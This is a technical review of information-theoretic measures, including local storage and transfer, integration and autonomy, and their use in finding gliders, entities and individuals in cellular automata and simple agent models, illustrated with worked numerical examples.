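Averaged over all cells and steps, storage is the mutual information between a cell's recent past and its next state. Averaged transfer is a conditional mutual information, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000 as transfer entropy. The averages are never negative, but the values at single points can be. A negative value means that knowing the cell's past (for storage) or its neighbour's state (for transfer) lowered the probability assigned to the next state that actually occurred.

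For rule 54, Lizier and colleagues started 10,000 cells at random, kept 600 steps, and set the history length k to 16. They estimated the probabilities by pooling every cell at every step, so the ensemble is the contents of one large run. At a point where a right-moving glider interrupts the background, they report these values, computed from unrounded probabilities:

| Source of information | Probability of the state that occurred | Score |
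|---|---|---|
| Cell's own history | falls from 0.52 to 0.25 | −1.09 bits of storage |
| Left neighbour, in the glider | rises from 0.25 to 1.00 | 2.02 bits of transfer |
| Right neighbour, in the background | falls from 0.25 to 0.13 | −0.90 bits of transfer |

Four steps earlier, the same cell had the same history and the background continued, which gave 0.66 bits of storage. A travelling glider therefore appears as negative storage with strong transfer in its direction of motion. Domains and blinkers appear as positive storage.

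A variant of the storage score covers a cell's whole future instead of only its next state. By this measure, the central columns of rule 54's blinkers hold 5.0 to 5.3 bits, compared with 1.9 to 3.2 in the background. Both ranges exceed the one bit that a two-state cell can hold by itself because neighbouring cells store the extra information and later pass it back.

This exchange with neighbours makes the choice of k important. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, tested it on rule 110, whose background repeats every seven steps. With k = 1, the gliders were no clearer in the transfer map than in the raw picture. They stood out once k reached 6, because six past states are enough to identify a cell's position in the seven-step cycle. With a shorter history, the cell's own repeating pattern returns through its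 neighbours and looks like information from elsewhere. At k = 16, only the leading edges of the gliders remained, and a stationary glider vanished from the map because its past fully predicted it. No finite k is exactly right, since a glider that passed long ago can still affect what a cell does next. In practice, k can't grow much beyond 16, because each history must occur often enough for its probabilities to be reliable.

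Measured transfer also depends on whether the calculation takes the other neighbour into account. In the background of rule 18, half of the cells are dead, in a checkerboard pattern over space and time. Each of the others becomes live only if exactly one of its two neighbours was live, as in the example of the pupils and their hats. The plain version of transfer is zero there, while the "complete" version, which conditions on the other neighbour, is about 1 bit. Both versions mark the walls between domains, but only the complete version shows transfer in the background.

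Averages over the whole automaton hide this local structure. Rule 22 has a higher average information transfer to the right than rule 110 (0.19 bits compared with 0.07), but its local maps contain no coherent structure.

### One run of a majority-finding automaton

Lizier and colleagues also studied an automaton with a task that people can interpret. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues had evolved its rule to make every cell live if most cells in the starting row are live, and every cell dead otherwise. Each cell updates using only its own state and those of its three neighbours on either side, so no single update can take in the whole row. The rule gives the right answer for more than 70 percent of starting rows.

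The run had 30,000 cells, 200 retained steps and a history length of 10. Early on, all-live or all-dead regions form wherever one state has a local majority. Where two such regions meet, a checkerboard can spread in both directions at one cell per step, marking the local majority as undecided. Elsewhere, a stationary boundary, or blinker, separates a live region from a dead one. When the edge of a checkerboard reaches a blinker, the region on the blinker's far side overruns the checkerboard at three cells per step. When two of these fast fronts collide, they create a new blinker.

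- Storage is high in the uniform regions and in the blinkers. The blinkers hold no more than the regions around them, because their columns are no more complicated.
- Transfer is high along the moving fronts. The fast fronts show up in the channel from the neighbour three cells away. The plain version also credits nearer neighbours with the same front, whereas the complete version is more likely to credit only the neighbour that caused the change.

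To find collisions, Lizier and colleagues add up the separate contributions and call the total separable information:

```
separable information = storage + transfer from each neighbour
```

A negative total means that the sources are misleading when taken one at a time, so the outcome must depend in part on their combination. In the majority run, the total is negative at the collisions, at about -1 to -2 bits for two of them and much lower for a third.

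In one rule 54 collision, two gliders meet head-on and leave a blinker. At the cell where they first meet, the total is −1.09 + 2.02 + 2.02 = 2.95 bits, so the filter does not mark a collision. One step later, the total is −3.00 + 0.91 + 0.90 = −1.19 bits, and the filter marks one. At this second step, the cell's history makes the actual outcome eight times less likely, while either neighbour alone only about doubles its probability.

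At the first of these two cells, each neighbour alone already determines the outcome, so the sum counts the same information twice. In *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) call the measure heuristic because it ignores such overlap, as well as information that sources provide only jointly. A more rigorous measure would be based on this joint information, called synergy, but when they wrote, a suitable definition existed only for two sources. The sum also gives negative values, weaker than those at real collisions, at every second cell along gliders in rule 54 after a collision, even when nothing further hits them. Lizier and colleagues interpret these as "virtual collisions" with a glider that fails to arrive, but in a collision detector they would be false alarms.

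Lizier and colleagues present these maps as the first quantitative evidence for an old conjecture that blinkers store information, particles transfer it and collisions modify it. The support is strongest for transfer, where the score identifies both the location and the direction of motion. The score matches collisions less closely because of the delay and the false alarms.

### Use outside cellular automata

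The formulas need only time series, so researchers have applied them to systems without a grid, and Wibral and colleagues describe several cases. Wang and colleagues computed information storage and transfer from the headings and speeds of individuals in a simulated swarm, and found that changes of motion crossed the swarm as coherent waves of transfer. Lizier and colleagues evolved a snake-like robot to maximise information transfer between neighbouring segments. The robot did not become especially fast, but waves of information travelled along its body, and only the local version of the measure revealed them.

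Recordings from the visual cortex of cats showed low information storage before a stimulus, negative storage just after it appeared, and raised storage while it lasted. As at the edge of a glider, the negative values mean that the past is no longer a good guide to what comes next. These results are harder to check than the automaton maps because nobody has an independent list of the objects a filter should find in cortex. Wibral and colleagues also warn that the results depend strongly on which data are used to estimate the probabilities.

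### Marked cells without identities

Even in cellular automata, different filters mark different cells as part of a glider. The older formal-language method, scanning from left to right, places rule 54's right-moving glider three cells to the right of the points where storage turns negative. In rule 110, it marks a right-moving glider three cells to the right of a point where transfer is strong. With long histories, the transfer filter omits stationary gliders, while the storage filter includes them. To outline an object, a researcher must therefore choose a filter and then decide how to join the marked cells.

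Joining them through time is a further problem. Biehl groups the filters of Shalizi, Lizier and their colleagues with one that Flecker and colleagues published in 2011, and notes that none was designed to detect entities. They can highlight gliders, but when two gliders collide and another emerges, they don't identify which of the two it is. In the head-on collision of rule 54, two gliders enter and a blinker remains. The filter marks the event, but doesn't determine whether the blinker is a new thing or a continuation of one of the gliders. If two identical gliders went in and two came out, the map of scores would be the same whether they had bounced off each other or passed through.

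Biehl argues that the difficulty arises because many methods first separate structures from their surroundings at each time step and only then try to match them from one step to the next. The matching is often obvious for a lone glider, but it usually fails when similar structures collide or overlap. He instead evaluates whole patterns extended in space and time, so each candidate already includes its own history and needs no matching.

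## Patterns whose parts make one another more probable

Martin Biehl, working with Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, looks for patterns whose parts make one another more probable. A monkey's leg makes the rest of a monkey much more likely to be nearby, but hardly changes the chance of finding a piece of tree trunk there. Similarly, an organism at one moment makes it more likely that one will be nearby a moment later. Because a pattern can cover several places and several time steps, Biehl uses a single criterion for both cases.

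### Scoring a pattern against its parts

To apply the criterion, Biehl cuts a pattern into parts and divides its probability by the probability it would have if the parts were independent. He calls the logarithm of this ratio the pattern's specific local integration with respect to that cut.

```
specific local integration
    = log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / ( p(part 1) × p(part 2) × ... ) ]
```

The probability of a part includes every run in which the part occurs, with or without the rest of the pattern, so the score is low if the parts often occur without one another. A score of zero means that the parts occur together exactly as often as they would if they were independent.

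The score can also be negative. Suppose the two parts of a pattern occur together in half of all runs, and each occurs without the other in a quarter. Each part then has probability 3/4, and independent parts would occur together in 9/16 of runs, so the score is log₂(8/9), or −0.17 bits. The highest possible score for a cut into n parts is n − 1 times −log₂ p(whole pattern), which a pattern reaches when no part ever occurs without the rest. Rare patterns can therefore score higher than common ones, so raw scores are hard to compare between patterns.

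Whether a pattern's parts make one another more probable can depend on how the pattern is cut. Biehl therefore defines complete local integration as the lowest score over all the ways of cutting the pattern into two or more parts, and counts a pattern as an entity if this minimum is above zero. He took the idea of searching for the weakest cut from work on integrated information, a measure of how much cause and effect a system loses when cut. Nihat Ay has proposed averaging over the cuts instead.

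Testing only the cuts that divide a pattern into two parts can wrongly identify it as an entity. Suppose three events each have probability 0.5, any two of them occur together with probability 0.21, and all three occur together with probability 0.12. Any one event makes the other two together more probable, because 0.12 is more than 0.5 × 0.21, and each cut between one event and the other two scores 0.19 bits. But if the three events were independent, they would all occur together with probability 0.125, which is more than 0.12. The three-way cut therefore scores −0.06 bits, so the three events are not one entity.

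### Two bits that never change

Biehl applies the definitions to a world of two bits over three time steps. Neither bit ever changes, neither affects the other, and all four starting states are equally likely.

| Pattern | Cut | p(whole) | Product of parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit's history | Into three single steps | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 bits |
| One bit's history | Into two parts | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
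| Both bits' histories | Between the bits | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 bits |

One bit's history has a minimum of 1 bit, so it is an entity. The two histories have a joint minimum of zero, so together they are not an entity, which is the right result for two independent bits.

The definition also admits less natural entities. For example, a bit's values at the first and last steps, without the middle step, occur together in half of all runs and score 1 bit. Any other two of a bit's three values also form an entity. Each run therefore contains eight entities, four for each bit, although an observer would count only two things. Biehl acknowledges that his small examples contain counterintuitive entities.

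### Cutting up a whole history

The method described so far tests a given pattern. The disintegration theorem, the main formal result of the thesis, also gives a way to find every entity in a complete run. One scores every way of grouping the run's place-and-time positions into pieces, then discards every grouping that has a finer version with the same or a lower score. The theorem states that every piece in the remaining groupings is either a single position or an entity, and that every entity in the run appears as a piece in at least one of them.

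To prove this, suppose a remaining grouping contained a larger piece that was not an entity. Some cut of that piece would score zero or less. Making that cut would give a finer grouping whose score was no higher, so the original grouping would have been removed. Conversely, every entity is a piece of some remaining grouping. The grouping that keeps the entity whole and leaves every other position on its own remains, because any finer grouping has to cut the entity, which raises the score.

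The two-bit world has six positions and 203 groupings, including the one that leaves the history whole. Their scores take five values.

| Score | Groupings with that score | Groupings that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 2 | 1 |
| 1 bit | 18 | 6 |
| 2 bits | 71 | 11 |
| 3 bits | 78 | 6 |
| 4 bits | 34 | 1 |

The survivor with a score of zero separates the two bits and leaves each history intact. Each of the six survivors that score 1 bit cuts one of the histories in two. Across all 25 survivors, the eight entities are the only pieces larger than a single position.

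Biehl also interprets the score in terms of description length. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so the score is the number of extra bits needed to describe a pattern part by part, ignoring the connections between parts. An entity is a pattern that takes more bits to describe part by part than as a whole, however it is divided. The lowest-scoring groupings of a history give its shortest part-by-part descriptions. On what he calls "a very speculative note", he suggests that people's division of their own history into things may serve a similar purpose.

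### A little noise joins the bits

In Biehl's other example, the two bits usually stay as they are, but noise makes every other transition possible. Suppose that at each step the pair keeps its joint state with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the other three states with probability 0.01. Each bit then flips 2 percent of the time, and both flip together 1 percent of the time, which is 25 times as often as if they flipped independently.

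In a run where nothing changes, the whole history has probability 0.25 × 0.97² = 0.2352. Each bit's own history has probability 0.5 × 0.98² = 0.4802, and the product of the two is 0.2306. The cut between the bits now scores 0.03 bits and every other cut scores far more, so the whole history is now an entity. Each bit's history is still an entity too, with a score of 0.97 bits.

This is a weakness of setting the threshold at zero, since even the faintest dependence merges things. Biehl mentions the option of keeping only the pieces of the lowest-scoring grouping, but does not adopt it. That rule would not help here, because every cut of this history scores above zero and the uncut history scores zero, so the rule would return the whole world as a single thing.

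An unlikely change lowers the score. The probability that a bit is 0 at one step and 1 at the next is 0.01, whereas independent values would give 0.25, so the pair scores −4.6 bits. The flip therefore ends one entity and begins another. A moving shape counts as one entity only if its earlier states make its movement probable.

### The cost, and a test in the Game of Life

The number of ways to group a pattern's cells into parts grows faster than exponentially with the size of the pattern. Ten cells can be grouped in 115,975 ways and fifteen in about 1.4 billion. The disintegration theorem reduces the work because only complete histories need scoring. For all 64 conceivable histories of two bits over three steps, the number of scores falls from 27,508 to 12,992, but it still grows faster than exponentially with size. A seven-by-seven grid in the Game of Life, followed for three steps, has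 147 positions. Because the rule is deterministic, only 2⁴⁹ runs (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) are possible, but each can be grouped in an astronomical number of ways.

Biehl and colleagues faced this problem in their test on the four-by-four wrapped grid. Its 48 positions over steps 8 to 10 can be grouped in more than 10⁴⁴ ways, so they calculated only the score for the cut into single cells. A positive score on this cut is necessary but not sufficient for a pattern to be an entity.

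Biehl and colleagues first scored the entire grid over the three steps for every distinct run. The empty grid scored 4.9, and the two best runs, not counting symmetric copies, scored 81.9 and 85.4. More active runs thus scored higher, although they concede that counting live cells would also separate these runs from the empty grid. The empty grid's score is positive because dead cells also make one another more probable.

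Next, they took a run with a moving shape and scored all 1,728,000 patterns that fix 14 of the 16 cells at each step. The scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4, and the positions in the highest-scoring pattern changed from step to step, which supports the claim that the measure can follow something that moves. But the entire grid scored higher, at 55.0, and a pattern that leaves out only two cells per step does not outline an object.

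Finally, they moved the starting grid down by one cell. The score of the original positions fell from 54.4 to 39.8, while the same positions shifted down by one cell scored 54.4. That match was guaranteed because the rule and the ensemble are the same everywhere on a wrapped grid. The drop to 39.8 shows why a fixed list of cells cannot represent the same object in different runs.

Biehl and colleagues had hoped to recover known shapes such as the blinker, along with the dead cells that belong to it. Their grid is so small that every cell is close to every other, and the strong dependences among the cells may hide any boundary. They call their results inconclusive on whether the method tracks structures that matter for agents.

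### Following an organism through its history

The argument that integrated patterns could represent organisms rests mainly on reasoning. Patterns handle the three tracking problems (metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation) almost by definition, because a pattern can include different cells or particles at each step and occurs in some runs but not others.

Patterns in general have these advantages, including useless ones, so the score still has to pick out the right ones. Biehl and colleagues argue that it would, though they have not calculated any of this. When a bacterium is about to absorb some molecules and expel others, its present state makes that exchange more probable than keeping the same molecules. A pattern that follows the exchange should therefore score higher than one that follows the original particles. They also expect a bacterium to be more integrated in space than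 a rock, because half a rock is still a rock and quite common, whereas half a bacterium is rare.

The score might also determine which glider, if any, survives a collision, a question that filters leave open. Biehl says this depends on gliders turning out to be entities in his sense. Even then, there might be more than one answer, since his entities can overlap. In the two-bit world, a bit's history over the first two steps and its history over all three are different entities in the same run.

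### Actions without free choice

Biehl separates the question of which patterns are entities from that of what entities do. His definitions of action and perception can be applied to any set of patterns taken as the entities, including Beer's gliders.

The definition of action compares runs in which different entities occupy the same cells at time t, in identical surroundings, and differ at t + 1. Biehl motivates it by observing that people tend to see actions where they cannot observe or understand the mechanism. For example, people once attributed lightning to Zeus and now explain it as an electrical discharge. An observer in the surroundings cannot predict what the entity will do, because the observer is in the same state in both runs. Even if the observer once knew which entity was present, it must have lost that knowledge.

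At t + 1, the two entities may occupy the same cells in different states, which Biehl and Polani call a value action, or occupy different cells, which they call an extent action. The two gliders that share their cells at one step and then head in different directions perform extent actions. The bit that never changes performs a value action at every step, because in another run the other bit has the same state and this bit has the opposite value. Biehl reports that one of the actions in his small worlds seems to cast doubt on the motivation for the definition.

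Pure chance is a harder case, since no observer can predict a coin toss either. Biehl and Polani leave it to the definition of entities to exclude such events, and complete local integration does so here. If a bit takes a fresh random value at every step, its three-step history has probability 1/8, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities, so the score is zero and there is no entity to perform the action.

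The definition agrees with an existing idea of autonomy in the standard model of an agent, where the agent and its environment are two interacting processes. Let M be the agent's state and E the environment's. Biehl and Polani show that actions are possible at time t exactly when H(M at t + 1 | E at t) is above zero, meaning that the environment's state leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state. Bertschinger and colleagues proposed this quantity in 2008 as one component of autonomy. Its maximum is log₂ n bits when the agent has n possible next states, and it is 1 bit for the unchanging bit.

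### Perceptions as groups of surroundings

In this account, perception is any influence of the surroundings on the entity. In the standard model, suppose the environment has three states, and the agent's chance of moving to a particular next state is 0.9 in two of them and 0.2 in the third. The agent has two perceptions, because the two environment states that give 0.9 affect its next state in the same way.

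Entities need a longer procedure, because a pattern already includes its own future. Biehl and Polani recover the open possibilities by comparing entities.

1. Collect all entities that are identical to the given one up to time t and still exist at t + 1.
2. Collect the surroundings at t that can occur with at least one of them.
3. Sort the entities into branches according to their state at t + 1.
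4. For each of the surroundings, calculate the probability of each branch.
5. Put surroundings that give the same probabilities into one group. Each group is a perception.

The restriction in step 1 means that an entity does not perceive surroundings that destroy it at once. For a glider, the procedure should give the same classes that Beer found by testing it in different surroundings. The procedure also works in worlds whose rules involve chance. Biehl is confident that his definition generalises Beer's but has not proved it.

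For step 4 to give proper probabilities, two different entities with the same past must never occur in the same run. Biehl and Polani call this condition non-interpenetration. The entities selected by complete local integration violate it, as the overlapping histories of a single bit show. Choosing a subset of entities that exclude one another avoids the problem, but the choice is arbitrary. When Biehl tried two such subsets for the same entity, the branch probabilities differed slightly. The entity criterion in his proposal is therefore not yet compatible with step 4, and he suggests that non-interpenetration might become a requirement for any definition of entities.

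### Soap bubbles and missing goals

Eric Smith pointed out to Biehl that soap bubbles also satisfy the intuition behind complete local integration. Half a bubble exists for a split second, but a whole one can last for minutes, so any part of a bubble makes the rest more probable. Biehl accepts the example and replies that an entity need not be an agent, since action, perception and goals are further requirements that distinguish agents from other entities.

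The reply is consistent, but it relies mostly on the goal requirement to exclude things that aren't agents. The action requirement excludes little. The perception requirement excludes more, since the unchanging bit has no perceptions, but a draught that alters a bubble's course would count as something the bubble perceives.

Biehl and Polani's account of action establishes that an entity could have done something else, but it does not rank the alternatives. A definition of goals, which is still missing, would have to explain how some alternatives serve the entity better than others. Orseau and Ring proposed choosing a "heart" pattern and counting an agent as successful for as long as that pattern exists. Biehl rejects this because the choice comes from outside, and he wants the world's own rule to determine which patterns are agents. He adds that the problem would become trivial if one could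 also choose the rule, since a rule that freezes every cell preserves any pattern. He hopes that the branch probabilities will let researchers apply measures from the standard model of agents to entities, and that one of these measures will lead to a definition of goals.

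## Individuals as systems that carry information into their own future

The standard model of an agent starts with a system already separated from its environment, so a researcher can immediately measure how much the system's next state depends on its own past. Some of the researchers who developed such a measure later proposed using information to find the system, by trying different divisions of the world and keeping those in which the system carries the most information into its own future.

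### Autonomy and the history of the environment

In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost noted with surprise that hardly anyone had tried to measure autonomy, although it is a basic concept in artificial life and many other fields. Their first measure is the conditional mutual information between the system's current and next states, given the history of the environment.

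```
autonomy = I(S'; S given history of E)
         = H(S' given history of E) − H(S' given S and history of E)
```

The first term is the component that Biehl and Polani linked to action, here accounting for the environment's whole history. Biehl explains its name, non-heteronomy, as meaning that this history does not determine the agent. The second term removes randomness, so a bit set by a new coin toss at every step scores zero, while the unchanging bit still scores 1 bit.

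The score can change completely depending on how much of the environment's history the calculation includes. Under elementary rule 240, every cell copies its left neighbour, so the entire row slides one cell to the right at each step. Suppose the system is a window of ten adjacent cells in a long circular row, with each cell's starting value set by a coin toss. At the next step, nine of the ten cells hold values that were already in the window, so the window scores 9 bits if the calculation includes only the environment's current state. But all nine values entered from outside at earlier steps, so each earlier environment state added to the calculation removes one bit. The score reaches zero once the history covers ten states, including the current one. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a short research report, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, but the window's memory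 holds only values that came from the environment.

Conditioning on the environment causes the opposite error when the system controls its surroundings. Suppose a system keeps one bit forever and the environment copies it. The environment's history then contains the bit, so the score is zero, although the system preserves the bit without help. When a system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore ignore the environment and use plain I(S';S), which is 1 bit here. When influence runs both ways, one cannot tell from the observed correlations which side caused them. They also define a "causal" version for cases where the researcher knows which variables act on which. An earlier working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues raised the possibility that autonomy is a defining concept of life.

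The neuroscientist Anil Seth published a version for continuous measurements in 2010, based on Granger causality, a method from econometrics that tests whether one time series helps to predict another. His measure, G-autonomy, compares the errors of two linear predictions of the system's next value, one from the environment's past alone and one that also uses the system's own past.

```
G-autonomy = ln ( error variance without the system's past
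                  / error variance with the system's past )
```

For normally distributed variables, G-autonomy equals twice the conditional mutual information, measured in nats. In a simulation of predators and prey, Seth found that evolutionary adaptation increased the agents' G-autonomy.

### Three forms of individuality

Bertschinger, Olbrich and Ay later joined David Krakauer and Jessica Flack to turn these quantities into a theory of what individuals are. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines individuals as aggregates that have temporal integrity and propagate information from their past into their future. The researchers wanted a definition that visitors to an exoplanet could use without knowing what kind of life to expect, so it mentions neither membranes nor reproduction. Most worker ants do not reproduce, and a virus relies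 on its host for most of the proteins it needs, yet both belong to something that persists and adapts. In this theory, individuality comes in degrees, can occur at any scale and can be nested.

The model has two channels, one for the system and one for the environment. Each gives the probability of its next state for each combination of current system and environment states. Together with a distribution over starting states, the channels define the ensemble. The information that the current states provide about the system's next state is I(S';S,E), and the chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split it.

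```
I(S'; S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E given S)
           = I(S';E) + I(S';S given E)
```

In the first line, everything that the system's own state can predict counts as the system's contribution, and the remainder counts as the environment's. The second line swaps the roles of system and environment. The article pairs three of the four terms with a form of individuality.

| Form | Symbol | Formula |
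|---|---|---|
| Organismal | A* | I(S';S) |
| Colonial | A | I(S';S given E) |
| Environmentally determined | nC | I(S';E given S) |

The colonial formula is the 2008 measure with the environment's history replaced by its current state alone, so the ten-cell window would score 9 bits on it. nC stands for non-closure. A system with nC = 0 is informationally closed, meaning that the environment adds no information about the system's next state beyond what the system's current state already contains.

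To interpret the three forms, Krakauer and colleagues divide the total information into four parts. One part is unique to the system, another is unique to the environment, a shared part is available from either, and a complementary part is available only from both together.

```
A*  =  shared         +  unique to the system
A   =  complementary  +  unique to the system
nC  =  complementary  +  unique to the environment
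```

They associate A* with organisms that have absorbed information about their surroundings through adaptation or learning, and A with microbes and other aggregates that depend on continuing exchange with their surroundings. The difference A* − A equals shared minus complementary information, which they interpret as the balance between what the system has encoded innately and what it must pick up through interaction. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the four parts in general, but the three formulas in the table do not depend on that choice.

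### Four one-bit systems

Four one-bit systems show how much the formulas' results can differ. The keeper never changes its bit. The copier takes on the value of its environment, which is set by a new fair coin toss at every step. The mixer has the same random environment and takes on the exclusive-or of S and E, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The tethered bit also copies its environment, but that environment is set by a single fair coin toss at the start of the run and then stays fixed.

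| System | I(S';S) | I(S';S given E) | I(S';E given S) | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unique to the system |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unique to the environment |
| Mixer | 0 | 1 | 1 | Complementary |
| Tethered bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | Shared |

The mixer combines S and E in the same way that the hat rule combines a pupil's two neighbours. S alone gives no information about the next value, but it gives one full bit once E is known. The tethered bit equals its environment after the first step in every run, so its current value predicts its next value perfectly, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the environment.

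The keeper and the tethered bit therefore score highest on the organismal measure, while the keeper and the mixer score highest on the colonial measure. The last column is the same however the four parts are calculated, because the three scores allow only one solution in each row as long as no part is negative.

If an experimenter flips the tethered bit, the environment restores it at the next step, whereas flipping the mixer's bit changes every later value. The mixer therefore carries its state forward, but an observer who sees only the system cannot detect this. Seth's G-autonomy would also miss it, because a linear prediction cannot use the combination of two bits.

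The mixer also exposes a mistake in an earlier version of the theory. In the 2014 preprint *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues expected single organisms to score high on A and colonies to score high on A* − A, which they thought would be large when system and environment act in synergy. But the mixer is pure synergy, and its A* − A is −1 bit. The preprint itself gives exclusive-or as the standard case in which A exceeds A*. The 2020 article removes the inconsistency by using A for colonies and A* for organisms. It also treats nC as a form of individuality, whereas the preprint took a high nC as a sign that the wrong unit had been chosen.

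The 2020 article has a worked example of its own, in which these four systems appear as extreme cases. The system and the environment each take the value +1 or −1. Without a constant bias term, the system's rule is

```
p(S' = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(αS + βE + γSE)))
```

A large α makes the system a keeper, a large β in a random environment makes it a copier, and a large γ makes it a mixer with its values relabelled. The article also gives the environment a memory, and in one setting the environment keeps its value in 98 percent of steps. A system that copies this environment exactly has A* = 0.87, A = 0 and nC = 0.13, so it is nearly a tethered bit. Krakauer and colleagues report the same trend, with high A* and low A and nC when β is strong and γ is weak. As γ grows, the two individuality measures diverge, and the colonial one is highest where α and β are small.

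### Growing a system until it stops improving

To find an individual, Krakauer and colleagues propose to move the boundary and watch the scores.

1. Pick some variables as the system and treat all the others as its environment.
2. Move one or more variables from the environment into the system.
3. Recalculate. If individuality rises and nC falls, the larger system captures more of the individual. If individuality does not rise, the added variable was unnecessary.
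4. Continue until no addition helps.

The 2014 preprint illustrates the idea with an animal. Adding its metabolism to a description of its motor system improves predictions of its behaviour, but adding a second animal's limbs should not.

The formulas do not support that expectation. If ΔS stands for the added variables, the chain rule gives

```
new A* = old A* + I(ΔS'; S given S') + I(S',ΔS'; ΔS given S)
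```

Neither added term can be negative, so neither A* nor A ever falls when the system grows. Two unrelated binary variables that never change score 1 bit each and 2 bits together. The second animal would likewise add whatever information it carries into its own future. Biehl's criterion, by contrast, correctly separates the two unrelated variables.

Expanding a system can raise or lower nC. It falls by the influence that the expansion brings inside the system and rises by the influence that the remaining environment has on the added variables. For the two keepers, nC is zero before and after they are combined, so a search that requires A* to rise and nC to fall would correctly keep them separate. In the sliding row of rule 240, each extra cell adds one bit to A*, but nC stays at 1 bit until the window covers the whole circle, when it drops to zero. A search that adds one cell at a time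 under the same requirement would never expand the window, and a search that compares all sizes would choose the whole row. Comparing all sizes would also select the entire grid in any other deterministic automaton, because that system has no environment and the highest possible A*.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are "not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals". They suggest a penalty on system size but do not specify one, and they leave the algorithm for future work. The algorithm would also require considerable computation, because n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, as the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat points out. A four-by-four grid has 65,534 such divisions.

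*Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality* (Bourrat 2024) divides the score by the system's entropy, so that a larger system does not score higher merely by having more states. One keeper and the pair of keepers then tie, both scoring 1. In the sliding row, a window of w cells scores (w − 1)/w, so larger windows still score higher. Bourrat notes that tissues and half-organisms may score as high as whole organisms. He suggests choosing the coarsest description that maximises the score, but that rule would again treat the two keepers as one individual.

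### Trials on simulated worlds

Krakauer and colleagues tested their formulas only on the pair of coupled units. Bertschinger and colleagues had already evaluated the autonomy measure in 2008 on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life and the 1974 simulation of a self-producing cell. They took the division between system and environment as given, but their analysis led them to question this "seemingly innocent" starting point.

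When a pattern is alone on an empty grid and viewed in a frame that moves with it, its surroundings never change, so A and A* are equal. If the pattern starts in a random one of its configurations, both are the base-2 logarithm of the number of configurations. A glider has 16 configurations and scores 4 bits, and a blinker has two and scores 1 bit. A block persists as well as the other two but scores zero, because it has only one configuration and so has no information to carry forward.

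A single cell of the Game of Life scores low on both measures. If its neighbourhood is random, its current state affects its next state only when exactly two of its eight neighbours are live. This happens in 28 of the 256 possible neighbourhoods, so A is 28/256, or 0.109 bits. A* is only 0.011 bits, because an observer who cannot see the neighbours does not know when the cell's current state matters.

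Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, calculated the mutual information between successive states of one cell for all 256 elementary automata. They ran each rule on ten cells for 200 steps from every possible starting row. For some rules, the result varied widely with the starting row. They object that a system's ability to respond to its environment is a property of its mechanism and shouldn't change with the starting conditions.

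In their alternative, they intervene to set the system and the environment to independent, uniformly random values, then apply the rule. They define flexibility as the total information minus what the system and the environment each provide alone.

```
flexibility = I(S'; S,E) − I(S';S) − I(S';E)
```

By the chain rule, this is A − A* under the intervention. It is 1 bit for the mixer and zero for the other three one-bit systems. The copier and the tethered bit now score the same on every measure, as they should, since they obey the same rule and differ only in what their environments do. For one cell under rule 110, with its two neighbours as the environment, flexibility is 0.70 bits. Across the elementary automata, Yang and colleagues found that average flexibility rises from rules that settle down to rules with complex behaviour. The result is independent of starting conditions only because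 they fixed the distribution, and cells in an actual run are rarely uniform or independent. Flexibility also doesn't locate individuals, since Yang and colleagues chose the cell as the system in advance.

### One boundary for every run

Biehl and colleagues objected that the measures in the 2014 preprint draw the same boundary in every run. Suppose, for example, that each run of a 100-by-100 wrapped grid starts with one glider at a random position, and the candidate system is a fixed window of five by five cells. The glider's three-by-three box fits inside that window in nine of 10,000 positions. In 99.9 percent of runs, the window does not contain a complete glider at the start, so its score does not describe gliders. The score in the moving frame avoids this problem, but it requires already knowing where the glider is in each run.

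The 2020 article cites related research by Biehl and colleagues on finding agents but does not answer the objection. Answering it would require systems whose membership varies from run to run, so the variables S and E would no longer stand for fixed parts of the world.

Doubrovinski raises another objection to averages. He measures how much a region's contents change per step in a single history. Suppose a region of 100 two-state cells starts with contents that no short program can reproduce. A chain of regions that changes by at most 5 bits per step then needs roughly 20 steps or more to reach empty space, so continuity keeps track of the object for a while. Simple contents such as a glider's can change to empty space much sooner, so an empty window can pass his continuity test. Almost all random contents are complex, so averaging over them hides this failure. Averages that consider one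 candidate at a time also leave out the problem of telling two exact copies apart.

### Correlation and cause

Two things can have high mutual information without either influencing the other, as with the two blinkers that start from one coin toss. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) rejected mutual information as a measure of self-production for that reason. Bourrat raises the same objection in detail to the information theory of individuality. He takes "propagating" information to mean that a system's earlier state is a cause of its later state. If the environment determines both, the two states correlate without either causing the other, as in the tethered bit. He therefore rejects A* as a measure of individuality. He also rejects nC, because it describes the environment's effect on the system and can be low for things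 that nobody would call individuals.

Bourrat replaces them with Â, the mutual information between S' and a value of S that an experimenter sets by intervention. The experimenter must choose how often to set each value, for example equally often or as often as it occurs naturally. Â is 1 bit for the keeper and zero for the tethered bit. Bourrat argues that in the simple two-channel model, Â equals the colonial measure A, which would make A the best of the three original formulas.

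That equality appears to have two exceptions among one-bit systems.

- **The mixer.** It has A = 1. If an experimenter sets its bit while the environment stays random, the next state is still a fair coin toss, so Â is zero.
- **A keeper whose environment copies it.** Â is 1, because the system preserves whatever value the experimenter sets. A is zero, because the environment already contains the bit.

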